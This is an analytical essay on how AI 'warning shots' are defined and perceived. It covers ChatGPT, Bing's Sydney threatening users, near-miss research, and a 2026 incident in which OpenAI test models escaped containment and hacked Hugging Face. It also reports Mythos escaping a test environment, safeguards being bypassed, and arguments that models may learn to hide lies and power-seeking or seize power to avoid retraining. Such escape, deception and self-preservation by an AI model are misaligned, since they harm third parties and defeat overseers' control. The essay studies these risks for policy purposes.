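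According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to make people change the rewards of the race, for example by making companies legally liable for the risks they create or by using a windfall clause, which commits the winner to share extremely large profits. The cancellation depends on another competitor deploying if one waits. That assumption wouldn't hold if a shock persuaded all the competitors that nobody should deploy and they could check that the others were keeping their word.

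ChatGPT is a worse case than the warning shots in this model, because it raised the expected prize more than the expected loss. A disaster would hurt everyone, but most of the profit would go to the winner, so a bigger prize makes winning more valuable relative to losing. Microsoft's investment and Google's hurried announcement of Bard are what one would expect from companies that had just learned the prize was larger than they had thought.

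ChatGPT meets some of the MIRI researchers' criteria but fails on backlash. They consider every criterion necessary, so by their standard it was not a successful warning shot. Pollsters found public support for a pause in September 2026, but that was too late to change this result, since it came nearly four years after the release and shortly after the insiders' much more frightening warnings.

### What if nobody had written the letters?

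Suppose OpenAI had released ChatGPT as it did, but nobody had published the pause letter or the statement on extinction. The world was in roughly this situation for 16 weeks, until the pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023. In that time, companies hurried to compete and New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks, but no government called a summit on extreme risks or set up an institute to study them.

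Sixteen weeks is a short time for a government to act, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened later. Geoffrey Hinton would probably still have left Google in May and explained why, and Bing's threats would still have been in the news. The EU would probably still have put duties on the makers of general-purpose models, since it had a draft law and ChatGPT had shown why such models mattered. But governments would have been less likely to take up extreme risk. Ursula von der Leyen would have had no statement from industry leaders to quote, and the British government, which announced its summit eight days after that statement, might have chosen a different subject or held no summit.

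Without the letters, ChatGPT would still have been a warning sign, because some people drew the conclusion for themselves. But it probably wouldn't have met the broad definition until someone else with standing in the field explained the danger to policymakers.

### What if there had been letters but no release?

Supposing only that ChatGPT was never released doesn't test much, because another company would soon have released a similar chatbot. For a cleaner test, suppose no company had offered the public a fluent chatbot by the summer of 2023, but the same people had still published the same two texts. The pause letter would then have asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than one most readers had never heard of.

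In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, which is a rough precedent for the letters of 2023. Stephen Hawking, Musk and thousands of others signed it, including many AI researchers. It made headlines and helped attract money for safety research, but no government called a summit as a result. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2015 signatories asked for research and their letter was much less alarming in tone.

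A later statement is closer in content. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a March 2024 warning from scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety that "decisive action is required to avoid catastrophic global outcomes from AI". By then ChatGPT was widely known but no longer a surprise, and this warning attracted far less public attention than the letters had, probably in part because it was the third such text in a year.

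Both precedents suggest that the 2023 letters would have reached fewer people without a chatbot that readers could try. The letters might still have persuaded some policymakers, because the heads of the leading AI companies had never before signed a warning of extinction. Under the broad definition, the letters would then have been a warning shot through communicated risk, though perhaps a weak one.

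Neither change to the facts affects whether ChatGPT counts under the definitions based on harm or misbehaviour, which depend only on what the program did. The answer does change under the definition based on salience, because the release and the letters both seem to have been necessary to make extreme risks salient. If an event counts whenever those risks would not have become salient without it, both were warning shots. If an event has to make them salient by itself, perhaps neither was, and the better candidate is the whole sequence of events from November 2022 to the end of May 2023.

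## Why do people classify the same event differently?

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and its internal code name, Sydney, briefly became famous. Some researchers took the threats as an early sign that companies couldn't control what they were building. Many other people read the same conversations and found them funny. Microsoft restricted the chatbot until the threats largely stopped, and few people outside the field now remember it as a warning.

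### Gwern's argument from Sydney

The pseudonymous writer Gwern concluded from this episode that there will be no warning shots about AI. A warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", writes Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a warning shot, by definition, nothing bad happens. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire a warning at a car and then kill the people inside, newspapers report a shooting.
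2. Any harmless failure of an AI system fits two descriptions. It could be a sign of a larger danger, or a minor bug that the developers have now patched.
3. Nothing in the event itself forces anyone to choose the first description.
4. Someone who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot has therefore promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

Gwern also explains why people usually prefer the second description. A system that is too weak to do harm looks incompetent, and people find incompetent threats funny. A small child who coldly threatens to kill a parent is funny because nearly all children grow up to be decent adults. People laughed at Sydney's threats in the same way, although nobody has a similar reason to expect AI systems to become decent.

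Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time, treated Sydney's behaviour as something to patch. Gwern argues that each patch left the underlying cause in place and that each new incident was less novel. About a year and a half later, people reported similar personalities in models from other companies, probably because those models had learned from the published conversations. By then Sydney was a running joke, and the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY".

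Gwern compares this with the normalisation of deviance, in which people who repeatedly see a fault cause no harm come to regard it as normal. The phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after a seal failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but those shuttles had landed safely. Investigators of such accidents nearly always find that people carried on after earlier warnings because nothing terrible had followed and they had reasons to continue.

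### Which definitions are circular?

The charge of circularity is strongest against definitions that depend on an event's effect. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's definition, for example, an event qualifies only if it changes the minds of most sceptics. Researchers can use this definition to count warning shots after the fact, but it doesn't help a sceptic decide what evidence ought to be convincing.

Definitions based on the kind of event mostly avoid disputes about whether people were convinced. Evan Hubinger's definition requires obvious, real-world harm from a deployed model, which an observer can look for without knowing how people reacted. Sydney's threats don't meet this requirement, however alarming people found them. Joseph Carlsmith's definition leaves more room for argument, because it is unclear whether Sydney was seeking anything. But this is still a question about the system rather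 than people's reactions to it, and experiments could help answer it.

Many people would also reject Gwern's first step. In much of the discussion, "warning shot" means a disaster that warns of something worse. A disaster that killed a thousand people would be hard to describe as a patched bug, but a sceptic could still dispute what caused the deaths or say that they are not evidence about superintelligence.

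Gwern's conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because people who can always dismiss a harmless failure won't necessarily do so. One way to make dismissal harder is to have sceptics write down in advance how they would interpret each possible event, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Without such a record, the effect of a harmless failure depends on how people usually react to near misses, which psychologists have studied.

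### Research on near misses

In a near miss, only chance prevents a bad outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers count near misses as successes, so organisations find it harder to learn from them than from obvious failures.

In one study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. The near miss and the failure differed only in luck, but participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and considerably lower after a failure.

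Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, all the participants saw the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. The danger felt smaller to them, even though they had the odds in front of them and hadn't miscalculated them.

Feeling safer is a mistake if the odds are known. Suppose a type of storm wrecks 40% of the vehicles that drive through it. A driver who has come through three of these storms still faces a 40% risk in the fourth. The driver's luck isn't very surprising, since the chance of surviving three storms is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

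If the odds are unknown, a little reassurance can be reasonable. Suppose the driver thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, which averages 30%. After one safe trip, the probability that the risk is 10% rises to 64%, and the average falls to about 24%. AI is closer to this case, because nobody has a long record of accidents from which to calculate a rate. But a near miss also shows that a safeguard has failed, which may be more informative than the lack of damage, and people who notice only that no one was hurt overlook it.

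A near miss can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied reactions to hazards such as hurricanes. According to the summary that Schneier (2015) quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred tend to take more precautions.

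The researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for specialists in workplace health and safety, explains that these are mostly ways of seeing an event rather than separate kinds of event. For example, an officer on the submarine B-59 refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, which can be seen as evidence that the rule requiring his consent worked or that one man's temperament prevented a nuclear war. AIHA adds that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and that few people other than safety professionals routinely see them as warnings.

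The choice depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures how inclined someone is to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. The researchers tested 21 questions on 298 people recruited online and kept 10. The scores helped predict how the same people would respond to a description of a disaster that nearly happened.

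This research supports Gwern's account of how people usually react, but not the claim that warnings can't work. It is a limited guide to AI because the participants mostly made hypothetical decisions about hazards such as storms, whose worst effects everyone can picture. Nobody has seen an AI system take over anything important, so people probably reach the reassuring interpretation even more easily. But people get news about AI through experts and journalists, who can stress how close the disaster was.

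### Elmore's hospitals

If people died, nobody could dismiss the event as harmless, but people would still have to agree on what caused the deaths. Holly Elmore imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise cost and suffering.

The public learns of the deaths one hospital at a time. The system has used different methods in different places, so one hospital blames a power cut and another, based on an IT worker's guess, blames a faulty software update. Commentators discuss the poor state of hospital computers. Lawyers prefer explanations that protect their clients, and one family suspects that somebody murdered their relative. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some who accept the truth start arguing about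 whether hospitals should keep such patients alive. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they think they have heard it before.

Every step goes badly in Elmore's scenario, and real investigators might do better. Several thousand extra deaths in one kind of ward would stand out in the statistics, and hospitals that had bought the same system could compare their records. Tracing the deaths to the system should be easier than tracing a pandemic to a chatbot. But her point about timing is convincing. People form an opinion from the first explanation they hear, which may come from someone who doesn't know about the other hospitals.

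Even when people know what caused a disaster, they may not see it as a warning about more powerful AI. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. On this view, such a disaster would be easy to blame on something else. If a terrorist used the weaker system to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to hurry to build a better defence.

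### What alarms officials and what alarms researchers

People's jobs affect which events they find frightening. The LessWrong commenter who thought the site's discussions focused too much on its own readers gave the example of a model caught copying its own weights. This would alarm AI researchers because a system that can copy itself is hard to shut down. National security officials might conclude that something odd had happened and the company had fixed it, which is the response Gwern would expect. The commenter thought these officials would worry more about AI that could design new weapons of mass destruction, break into critical infrastructure or suddenly improve a country's military strength.

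Another commenter said officials are also alarmed by events their own agencies have told them to watch for. If the US president's daily intelligence briefing listed three warning signs of some danger and reported six months later that two had occurred, the White House would take notice. AI researchers who want an event to count as a warning would then have to persuade intelligence analysts beforehand that it matters.

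The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 fits this account well. Mythos was extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), it alarmed financial regulators and much of the American security establishment, including the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA. In early June the Trump administration, despite its opposition to AI regulation, created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Later that week it temporarily put export controls on Mythos and a more restricted version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

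These officials were reacting mainly to what the model could do, and a display of capability had moved a reluctant government in about two months. But they feared that hackers would use the model against banks and government networks. They could fear this without believing that the model might act against its makers, so the episode did less to draw their attention to the danger that worries most AI safety researchers.

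### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident combined all three routes to attention because it did some harm and displayed a startling ability, and OpenAI and others later presented it as a public warning.

The harm was limited. The models obtained some login credentials and internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The incident was therefore partly a near miss, although Hugging Face had suffered a real break-in.

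Many people called it a warning shot, but they had different dangers in mind:

- OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a warning shot "for us and for the world". OpenAI took it as evidence that capable AI agents without proper safeguards can take dangerous actions that no human directed.
- Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* is mostly about defending computer networks. Experts told Axios that models anyone can download would have similar abilities within months, and that criminals would use them.
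- 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, from an organisation that gives career advice, treats it as a sign that people could permanently lose control of the future.
- Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that it was a "clear warning shot" about misalignment, which people had often dismissed as science fiction.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Kahn and Forlini that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments", including Mythos, and doubted that the Hugging Face incident would lead to regulation by itself. His view resembles Kokotajlo's later concession that a series of smaller events could persuade people as well as one large one.

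Some policy researchers call a warning shot "clean" when AI is unambiguously at the centre of the event. The Hugging Face incident comes close to this. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it "a quintessential warning shot", Common Dreams reported. After most cyberattacks, people can blame a criminal or a foreign government and treat AI as just a tool. In this case, no human attacker had chosen the target, and OpenAI had tried to prevent its models from reaching the internet.

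### Had the models gone rogue?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, accepted these facts but disputed the usual description of them. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. In his view, the system had cheated on a test but had not run amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

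The two men agreed that the system had no malicious plan of its own, but disagreed about whether its instructions covered only the goal or also the acceptable ways of reaching it. If a manager tells an accountant to raise money and the accountant robs a bank, nobody says that the accountant did as instructed. But people know without being told that robbery is off limits, and researchers worry about whether AI systems can be relied on to know such things. Woodward's description is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that will do almost anything to finish its task can be dangerous without rebelling.

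Others focused on OpenAI's mistakes. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. He described the behaviour as "specification gaming", a long-documented problem in which a system satisfies the wording of a task without doing what its designer wanted. He thought the main story was that OpenAI had failed to contain its own test. This is similar to the patched-bug reading, except that the fault lies in the laboratory's security rather than in the model.

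Gkoutzis also thought OpenAI's remarks about the model's hacking ability worked as an advertisement. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was publicity first and an apology second. That may be a fair criticism of the wording, but OpenAI didn't invent the break-in. Booth reports that Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and went to the police before anyone there knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later.

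The definitions from earlier AI debates don't settle how to classify the event either. Carlsmith's examples of warning shots include breaking out of a contained environment and gaining unauthorised access. Hubinger's definition requires a *deployed* model, but the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Read literally, his definition excludes an event that did obvious harm to a real company, though in 2020 it was reasonable to assume that a test would stay in the laboratory.

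People who agreed that AI had caused a serious incident also drew opposite conclusions about whether to make powerful models easier or harder to get. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because the leading American ones refused to analyse it. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders needed unrestricted models that they could run themselves. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict such models, and thought governments that did so would owe companies more help with their defence.

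### Why people noticed this incident and not earlier ones

Similar things had happened before. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay written in August 2026, lists several incidents that could have served as warnings but mostly passed without much reaction:

- Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code made front pages, but interest faded within a month.
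- Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic never gave this attack an announcement of its own.
- In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had escaped from a test environment, but the details were deep in a 244-page document.
- On 1 July a security company described what it believed was the first ransomware attacker to be automated from start to finish. Few people outside specialist publications heard about it.

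The essay suggests that the July incident got through to people partly because it made a good story and partly because OpenAI itself stressed its importance. It concludes that people have to create warning shots by finding important incidents and presenting them well. This is close to Gwern's view that a warning shot is a conclusion an audience draws, but it is more hopeful because others can help the audience draw it.

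Presentation can't be the whole explanation. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, a human had decided to attack, so people could classify them as crime and espionage. Mythos escaped, but it didn't break into an uninvolved company. The Hugging Face incident involved both a real victim and an attack that no human wanted. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI's incident was more serious than the ones Anthropic disclosed afterwards, and that this may partly explain why legislators singled OpenAI out.

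The incident then changed how people classified events that had already happened. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which Anthropic blamed on an outside evaluator's faulty set-up. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a small German website in May and June. Nobody had publicly called any of these events a warning before July.

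Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs of its own. According to OpenAI, one internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. An anonymous employee told Booth that the incident felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while" and staff had always tried to patch them. This is probably the best evidence for Gwern's argument, because the people who had seen the most near misses had learned to treat fixing them as routine.

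The law encourages the same habit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to disclose this incident. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. A high threshold spares officials many trivial reports, but it also lets companies decide whether to tell the public about near misses.

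### What followed

On 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen describes in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition doesn't depend on the system's motives, so it avoids the argument about whether a system has gone rogue.

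The Act is still a bill, and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on it. People can easily confuse it with the AI Emergency Button Act, a separate Senate bill that Republican John Kennedy brought forward in September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance that bill and didn't get it. Any one senator can block such a request, so the result doesn't show how many opposed the idea.

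Other bills had no clearer path to passage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three in the Senate, including Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, none with a timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before the November elections essentially gone. Although the problem had reached the agenda and bills were ready, the decision window had not opened.

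Republicans and Democrats agreed that OpenAI should answer questions, but they did not agree on a law. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. A week later 30 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and, according to 80,000 Hours, called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless".

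OpenAI itself gave up more. It paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also discusses safeguards for its forthcoming Astra model in the same document, so it had slowed down but not stopped. More than 100 companies signed a pledge on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but the pledge had no binding commitments. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* predicts that the response to a cyberattack will be better defence, as in this pledge, rather than a backlash against AI.

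In the first weeks after the July incident, a Platformer columnist complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied, and disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. In mid-September, YouGov found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. But Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with his own warning six days before the poll was reported, so the poll can't isolate the July incident's effect on public concern.

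### How the incident compares with ChatGPT

Both events came from the same company and involved language models, which makes them easier to compare than ChatGPT and Chernobyl.

| | ChatGPT's release | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Little that was obvious at first | A break-in at a real company, with limited damage |
| What OpenAI wanted | The system mostly did it | The models did something OpenAI had tried to prevent |
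| Surprise | Large for the public, smaller for specialists | Large for many officials, smaller for specialists and some OpenAI staff |
| Attribution | Everyone knew at once that it was AI, and whose | AI was suspected at once; OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later |
| Link to extreme risk | Others drew it, mostly months later | Researchers drew it within days, and OpenAI within weeks |
| Companies' response | Competition and investment | A partial pause, security work and a voluntary pledge |
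| Response in Congress | Hearings and many bills, mostly later | A bill within two days, then letters and an investigation, but no law so far |

In both cases, the people closest to the technology were among the least surprised. The MIRI researchers require a warning shot to be unexpected, so under their criterion the same event can be a warning shot for a senator but not for an engineer.

The two events differed most in how much of the danger people had to imagine. ChatGPT's users had to imagine it themselves. People who heard about the July 2026 break-in learned that an AI system had already done something its makers had tried to prevent, and they had only to imagine a worse target. This difference probably explains why companies hurried to copy ChatGPT, while OpenAI paused some of its work after the break-in. But the break-in also demonstrated an ability that an intelligence agency or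 a criminal could want to use.

Timing also made the later event more likely to be seen as a warning. When ChatGPT came out, few legislators had thought about losing control of AI, and hardly any had a bill to propose. By July 2026 they had heard nearly four years of argument about it, and Mythos had alarmed security officials only three months earlier. If the same break-in had happened in November 2022, it might have looked like an embarrassing failure at a little-known laboratory, and the company might have fixed the flaw without telling anyone.

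## Is a broad or a narrow definition more useful?

People use the term "warning shot" when they forecast, compare historical cases, plan for political openings and try to persuade others. No single definition suits all of these.

A forecaster needs a question that somebody can eventually settle. The Metaculus forecasting question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks whether such an event will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In January 2025 the combined forecast of 136 users was 80%. In 2032, people who disagree about almost everything else in AI could accept the answer, but they would probably still disagree about whether an event had made extreme risks salient. However, a narrow question can also count events that say little about those risks. For example, a faulty trading program could lose $1 billion without teaching people much about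 extinction.

Historians have few cases to compare, so a broad definition is more useful to them. A definition that required deaths would exclude the ozone hole and Three Mile Island. But a researcher who collected only events that had made a danger salient would overestimate how reliably warning shots get attention, because the sample would leave out those that failed to. It is safer to start, as Birkland did, with events that could have made a danger salient, whether or not they did.

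A broad definition also suits policy planners. Openings for new policy may come from a product launch, a resignation or a laboratory result, and most are small. The Option Space post recommends using each one to test how governments coordinate and to develop "modular" policies that officials could adopt quickly. A group that had prepared only for a disaster would have had little to offer in the months after ChatGPT's release.

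A broad definition is riskiest for campaigners. One commenter on *Preparing for a Warning Shot* thought that people in AI safety can make only so many alarming claims before everyone stops listening, and should set a higher bar for the demonstrations they publicise. For an audience that doesn't know the debate, it may be best to describe the event without calling it a warning shot. A senator can check whether an AI system broke into another company's computers, but would have to accept a theory of AI risk to agree that the break-in was a warning shot.

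### An argument that changes its meaning halfway

The availability of both definitions makes a particular mistake easy:

1. Warning shots about AI will come.
2. Warning shots make governments act.
3. So governments will act.

The first claim is nearly certain if the term is broad enough to include a laboratory finding or a startling product. People who make the second claim usually mean the narrow sense, something like Chernobyl. The conclusion follows only if the term means the same thing in both claims. Few people would write the argument down like this, but someone can easily pick up the first claim in one conversation and the second in another. In the thread on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, one person's estimates ranged from 95% for minor incidents to 20% for a failed takeover, so much depends on which of these the listener has in mind.

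The table uses invented figures to show how large the error can be. They cover an imaginary five-year period, and each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| | The event happens | Governments accept that it shows a catastrophic danger | They respond adequately | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: any harm, finding or demonstration that could draw attention to extreme risks | 95% | 20% | 20% | 3.8% |
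| Narrow: an AI system causes at least 100 deaths | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Mistaken mixture: broad event, reaction to a narrow one | 95% | 50% | 30% | 14% |

The broad total includes the chance that a disaster happens and leads to an adequate response, so it can't be lower than the narrow total. Taking the first figure from the broad row and the other two from the narrow row gives about 14%, nearly four times the correct answer. Other figures would change the gap, but mixing the rows this way will always give an overly optimistic result if broad events are more common and disasters provoke a stronger reaction.

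The same mistake can make people too pessimistic. ChatGPT was a warning shot only in a broad sense, if at all, so governments' response to it is weak evidence about how they would react to mass deaths. Someone who overlooks this might argue that ChatGPT was a warning shot, that governments took little lasting action, and that a disaster therefore wouldn't move them either.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking about the event and the response separately. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. The combined forecast of 22 users was a 69% chance that it would be insufficient. That is a small group, and people may disagree about what would be sufficient, but these forecasters didn't assume that a huge number of deaths would lead to an adequate response.

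The calculation by elifland also treats the steps separately. Its 75% chance of at least one warning shot rested partly on a broad view of what would count as one, because elifland thought an event might not have to represent the danger accurately as long as it scared people about AI and someone had a plan ready. To be consistent, the later figures must also be estimates of how people would react to that kind of event.

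### Why attention may not be enough

Some researchers expect that if AI advances gradually, people will notice misaligned systems early and have time to fix them. Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be overoptimistic, even if the early incidents make everyone worry.

One reason is that the problem may be hard. Suppose developers catch a system lying and train it by penalising lies. The system may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. This would correct the behaviour they could see without changing the objective behind it, and might even teach the system more about which lies they can detect.

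The incidents may also stop before anyone has solved the problem. Carlsmith expects fewer of them as systems get better at predicting what people will notice, and adds that this ability may be closely related to the ability to recognize why power is useful. If so, a system might start to seek power and learn to hide it at almost the same time, leaving a very short period of clumsy attempts, or none. People might then conclude that earlier systems misbehaved only because they weren't clever enough. This argument applies only to misaligned systems, so it gives no reason to expect fewer warnings about criminals or terrorists who use AI.

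Companies and governments might also understand the danger and carry on. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

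### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Competition is probably the most important reason to carry on. In the model of an AI race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, a larger shared disaster doesn't deter the competitors, and their payoffs show why. The first of the two competitors to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

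- *V* is the value of the prize if the system is safe.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *D* is the damage that each competitor suffers if it isn't.
- *I* is the leader's cost of investment.
- *S* is the follower's share of the prize.

Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A competitor who expects the other to deploy will want to go first if the leader's payoff is higher. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels.

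Suppose that the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0, and that *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *π* is 90% and *D* is 500. The leader can expect to gain 90 − 50 − 10 = 30, while the follower can expect to lose 50, so going first is better by 80. If a warning shot then convinces both competitors that *D* is really 2,000, the leader can expect to lose 120 and the follower 200. Going first is still better by 80, so both still want to go first, although each would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region", and it covers more cases as *D* grows.

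The example also shows a gap in Tan's argument that a warning shot will change little unless it changes the payoffs of the race. A real disaster would probably raise people's estimate of *D* but also lower their estimate of *π*, which doesn't cancel out. If *π* fell from 90% to 50%, the advantage of going first would fall from 80 to 40. Both competitors would still go ahead in this example, because the prize is so large compared with the investment that *π* would have to fall below 10% to stop them. With a smaller prize or a more expensive system, the same fall in *π* could persuade both to wait.

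The model also assumes that the competitors are equally matched and would suffer equally. Its most important assumption is that if one of them waits, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes attacking first less attractive. In another model, published by Abraham, Kavner and Moon through the research organisation RAND in 2025, the competitors are still deciding whether to race. Restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first. If that model is closer to the truth, a frightening event could encourage restraint, provided it came early enough.

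Tan's remedies change the parts of the payoffs that don't cancel. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 45% of the prize would remove the reason to go first. A financial penalty that only the leader pays would also help, and Tan calculates that it should be 2*D*, the damage to both competitors together. Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the calculation is more useful for disasters that people would survive. Tan argues that even a smaller penalty would make deployment less attractive.

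OpenAI partially paused after the Hugging Face incident even though no government had changed the rewards of the race. This still fits the argument, because the embarrassment and official inquiries fell mainly on OpenAI, so they wouldn't cancel out as a harm shared equally with its rivals would. A small accident that is clearly one company's fault may therefore slow that company down more than better evidence of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

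### Preparing without waiting

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* (2026) argues that almost nobody is working on how to respond to a warning shot. The post doesn't claim that one is likely, but it gives reasons to take the possibility seriously. Developers now retrain and replace their models often. A model that expected to lose its present goals in the next round of training couldn't wait years for the perfect moment, so it might make a desperate attempt to seize power and fail. A system with uneven abilities might also overestimate its chances.

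The main argument for preparing is that governments could react to an ambiguous event either well or badly, and preparation might influence which they do. Many officials are also reluctant to regulate a danger that has only been predicted. After an incident, campaigners can make the much easier request that officials respond to a failure that has already happened.

The MIRI researchers who devised the eight criteria for a successful warning shot, however, think it quite plausible that no event will ever produce an appropriate response, and conclude that policymakers shouldn't wait for one. Some disasters could use up the time that a warning is supposed to provide. A severe pandemic might keep governments fully occupied while AI companies carried on much as before. If a hostile country used AI to attack the power grid, the public would probably direct its anger at that country. *Will there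 be warning shots?* similarly recommends reacting to the warnings already visible.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A campaigner can ask for a law today and have a bill ready for the week after an accident, and much of the work is the same. The positions do conflict if a group holds back its boldest proposal until an incident makes it sound reasonable, because that is the waiting the MIRI researchers warn against.

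### Is it wrong to hope for one?

Holly Elmore has often heard people on her side say that they just have to hope for warning shots. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, she calls it callous to hope for a disaster that would make campaigners' work easier, since they are trying to prevent disasters. She also thinks this hope distracts them from persuading people with the evidence they already have.

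Her objection is convincing against the narrow definition but much weaker against the broad one. Someone can hope that researchers publish an alarming result without wanting anyone to get hurt. They can also expect a disaster, or think a small one would be better than a large one, without hoping for either. In practice, these attitudes can be hard to separate. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* acknowledges that its advice could create bad incentives, and recommends that anyone working on the subject explicitly discourage people from manufacturing warning shots.

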